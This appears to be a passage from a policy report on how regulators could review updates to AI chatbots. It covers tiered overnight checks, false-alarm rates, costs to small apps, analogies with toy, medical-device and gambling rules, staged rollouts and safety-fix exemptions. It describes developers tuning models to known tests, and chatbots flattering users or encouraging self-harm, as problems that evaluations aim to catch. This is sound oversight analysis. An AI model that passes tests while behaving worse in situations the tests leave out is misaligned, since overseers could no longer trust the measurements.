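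Under a blanket rule, every update would wait two weeks for a full review. The reviews would cost $2.8 million a year. One team can complete only 26 reviews a year, so the developer would need at least two teams to keep its updates from queuing.

Under a tiered rule, only the eight major releases automatically get the full review. Each of the other 32 updates gets an overnight check, in which simulated users hold 1,500 short conversations with the new version and 1,500 with the old one. The check costs about $2,000 in computing and $1,000 for a day of a tester's time. If it finds a possible problem, the update gets the full review too.

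| Scheme | Total delay across 40 updates | Average delay per update | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of everything | 560 days | 14 days | $2.8 million |
| Tiered, no false alarms | 144 days | 3.6 days | $0.66 million |
| Tiered, false alarms on 10% of checks | 189 days | 4.7 days | $0.88 million |
| Tiered, false alarms on 51% of checks | 374 days | 9.3 days | $1.8 million |
| Tiered, with a second night before full review | 176 days | 4.4 days | $0.78 million |

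The 51% is the false-alarm rate worked out earlier for 14 unrelated behaviours, each tested at the 5% level. Half of the harmless updates would then go to full review, and the scheme would lose much of its advantage. Testers can avoid most of this by repeating the check the next night and sending an update to full review only if the same behaviour stands out again. The chance of a false alarm then falls to

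$$1-(1-0.05^2)^{14} \approx 3.4\%$$

or about one unnecessary full review a year.

But requiring detection on a second night also makes the check less sensitive. One night's conversations would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a harmful behaviour from 4% to a little over 6%. The chance of detecting it on both nights is only 64%. A rise from 4% to 12% would almost certainly show up both times, so requiring a repeat is reasonable for most behaviours, though a single alarm should be enough for replies that encourage suicide.

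The tiered scheme would be as slow as the blanket one only if more than nine in ten checks raised false alarms. A stronger reason to review every update in full is that the short conversations in overnight checks can miss faults that appear only after hundreds of messages or when the chatbot remembers its user. Testers could measure how often this happens by fully reviewing a few randomly chosen minor updates each year. Three such reviews would add $210,000.

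### What the delay costs users

The budget leaves out what users lose while they wait for an update to be reviewed. For most features the loss is small, and companies often make some users wait anyway. OpenAI released its June memory upgrade first to paying users in the United States and planned to extend it to free users and other countries over the following weeks. A review could run during part of that time.

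An outside review can also improve a model. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 after the US administration asked for a delay, and Altman said the company made "many changes" after discussions with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). It is unclear whether any of those changes concerned the model's manner. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models the same week, so a company that waits may lose customers to rivals that don't. A rule that applied to all the companies would reduce that problem.

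Delaying a safety fix is harder to justify. In the invented example used earlier for ChatGPT, one version gives harmful replies to 12% of 560,000 vulnerable users a week and another to 4%. If the 4% version is the new one, holding it back two weeks for review would lead to about 90,000 extra harmful replies, the kind of harm the review is meant to prevent.

Some safety measures are less urgent. OpenAI announced its trusted-contact feature in February 2026 but did not begin rolling it out until May. Another two weeks would have mattered much less than those three months.

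### The advantage to large firms

OpenAI now sells a subscription for $500 a month. Fewer than 500 of these subscriptions would pay for the blanket scheme for a year.

Even the tiered scheme would be expensive for a small companion app. With two major and eight minor updates a year, the reviews would cost $164,000 before any false alarms, about a sixth of the revenue of an app that earned $1 million a year. CPSC's *Section 610 Rule Review of 16 CFR Part 1107*, a 2021 staff review of the American testing rules for children's products, treats costs above 1% of revenue as potentially significant. The app would need to earn more than $16 million a year for the review costs to fall below 1%.

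CPSC staff found that testing remained a significant cost for some small toy and clothing firms despite years of attempts to reduce it. About 2,300 businesses registered for the small-batch exemption in 2019, but many firms that count as small under other government rules earn too much to qualify. The agency also exempted materials known to be low in lead, such as untreated wood, from lead testing, and it let laboratories use a quicker X-ray method for some others.

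A regulator could charge small apps less and run the overnight check itself instead of exempting them. It could also build the simulated users once and share them, so that ten small companies would not each have to hire psychiatrists to write similar profiles.

### How other regulators treat a changed product

For children's products in the United States, a material change is one that could affect whether the product still meets the rules. CPSC's *Material Change Testing* gives the example of a painted wooden toy car. If the manufacturer changes its paint supplier, it needs to test only the new paint. But if it changes the supplier of the metal axles, it may have to retest the whole car, because a weak axle could produce small parts that a child might swallow.

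Changing one part of a chatbot, like changing a toy's axles, can affect the whole product. A new memory feature can make an unchanged model more agreeable, so testing the memory alone would show little. The toy rule also covers changes that a supplier makes. Many companion apps could run on another company's model, and under a similar rule an app would need a new check when that model changed, even if the app's developer had changed nothing.

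Manufacturers decide for themselves whether a change is material, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires them to exercise "due care". That works fairly well for paint, because the risk of lead in paint is well known. A chatbot company could be very careful and still misjudge an update, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices agree on some changes with it in advance. Its final guidance on this is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*, the maker's plan describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and validate them, and what effects they might have. The maker can then make those changes without a new application for each one. Some modifications still require a new submission,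 according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

A chatbot company could agree a similar plan with its evaluator. The plan might let the company edit the system prompt at any time, provided that the new version endorsed delusions in no more than 5% of an agreed set of conversations and praised reckless plans no more often than a fixed earlier version did. An edit that exceeded either limit would need a full review. The plan would suit frequent, routine changes, and the company would know the limits before it started work. It would be less useful for a new kind of feature, such as the always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, which can now text their users first. Nobody could have set sensible limits for these agents without first studying how people responded to them.

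Under British gambling rules, a change that affects a game's fairness is major and needs outside retesting, while the company can test a minor change itself. For every change, the Gambling Commission requires a written record of what changed, how the company graded it and why, and which manager approved it. According to the Commission's *Annual games testing*, an approved test house checks a random sample of both kinds once a year to see whether the company graded them correctly. RPC reports that the companies preferred this to frequent retesting of minor updates, and that it let them release those updates sooner.

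The random audit would work well for chatbots. A company that had to give written reasons for calling an update minor would find it harder to claim afterwards that nobody had considered the question. Grading updates would work less well, because a game developer usually knows whether new code affects the odds, but a chatbot developer often cannot tell from the description of an update whether the model will flatter people more.

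### Letting measured behaviour trigger the review

If nobody can predict an update's effect, the obvious solution is to measure it. Every change, whatever the company called it, would go through the overnight check, and whether it needed a full review would depend on the results. A renamed model that behaved like the old one could be released the next day, but a one-line prompt edit that doubled the praise for reckless plans would need a full review first. The tester would have to check the finished app, just as the Gambling Commission expects games to be tested in the software and environment intended for live use.

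Someone would still have to set the threshold. A single combined score would be simpler than separate limits for each behaviour, and perhaps steadier, since Kirgis and colleagues' two human graders agreed somewhat better on overall good and bad behaviour (a correlation of 0.52) than on individual behaviours. But a large improvement in one behaviour could then hide a deterioration in another. A reasonable compromise would be to set separate limits for the most dangerous replies and use a combined score for everyday manner.

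The main weakness is that developers may tune their models to a test they know, as carmakers did with crash tests. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Suppose the check catches a worse version 80% of the time. A team that submits five slightly different, equally bad variants has about a 67% chance that at least one passes, and the team may sincerely believe it has fixed the problem.

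Testers can make the tests harder to game by recording every attempt and requiring a full review after a second failure. They can also keep some scenarios private. If a chatbot praises reckless plans in 3% of the published scenarios but 11% of equally difficult private ones, its developer has probably tuned it to the published set.

But private questions don't stay private for long, because testing a company's app means sending them to its servers, which can store them. With 40 updates a year, the company would receive the same set 40 times. Its contract could forbid training on the questions, and an embedded evaluator with access to the training data could check that it complied. Without such access, testers would have to keep writing new scenarios, which would take more of the clinicians' time.

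Some tuning to the test is welcome. If the test covers people who want to stop taking their medication, and a company trains its chatbot to discourage them, users are safer. The danger is that people then assume the chatbot has also improved in situations the test leaves out.

### Staged rollout and emergency fixes

A company can also limit harm by releasing an update to a few people first. Suppose 1% of users get it immediately, 10% have it after two days, and everyone has it after five. The average user waits 4.7 days. If the company finds a fault on the fifth day and withdraws the update, users have had about 6% of the exposure they would have had with an immediate launch. Keeping the update at 1% for two weeks would delay it for nearly everyone as long as a full review does, though the company would learn more from real conversations.

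There is some evidence that companies can catch faults this quickly. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The update was only supposed to change the length of replies. But flattery might not trigger such flags, so a company would have to monitor for it specifically.

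OpenAI's recent rollouts would make poor experiments because the company often starts with paying customers. In October 2026 it gave GPT-6 to subscribers first and began extending it to free users the next day. Subscribers may use ChatGPT more for work and less for companionship, so dependence could be much rarer among them. Releasing an update first to a random 1% of all users would provide a fairer comparison.

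Urgent fixes need an exemption from advance review. A company should never need permission to return to a version that has already passed. If it discovers that its chatbot is encouraging self-harm, it should be able to edit the system prompt within minutes, as OpenAI did to curb flattery in April 2025. The overnight check could run after the edit, with a full review within two weeks if the edit stayed in place.

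A company might call every update a safety fix to use the exemption. The regulator could discourage this by publishing how often each company used it and by limiting it to updates that only fix a safety problem. Honest companies would probably not need it often. OpenAI released eight model revisions under existing names in the year to October 2026 and did not present any of them as mainly a safety fix. Most could have waited a night because they concerned tone, accuracy or how well the model followed instructions.
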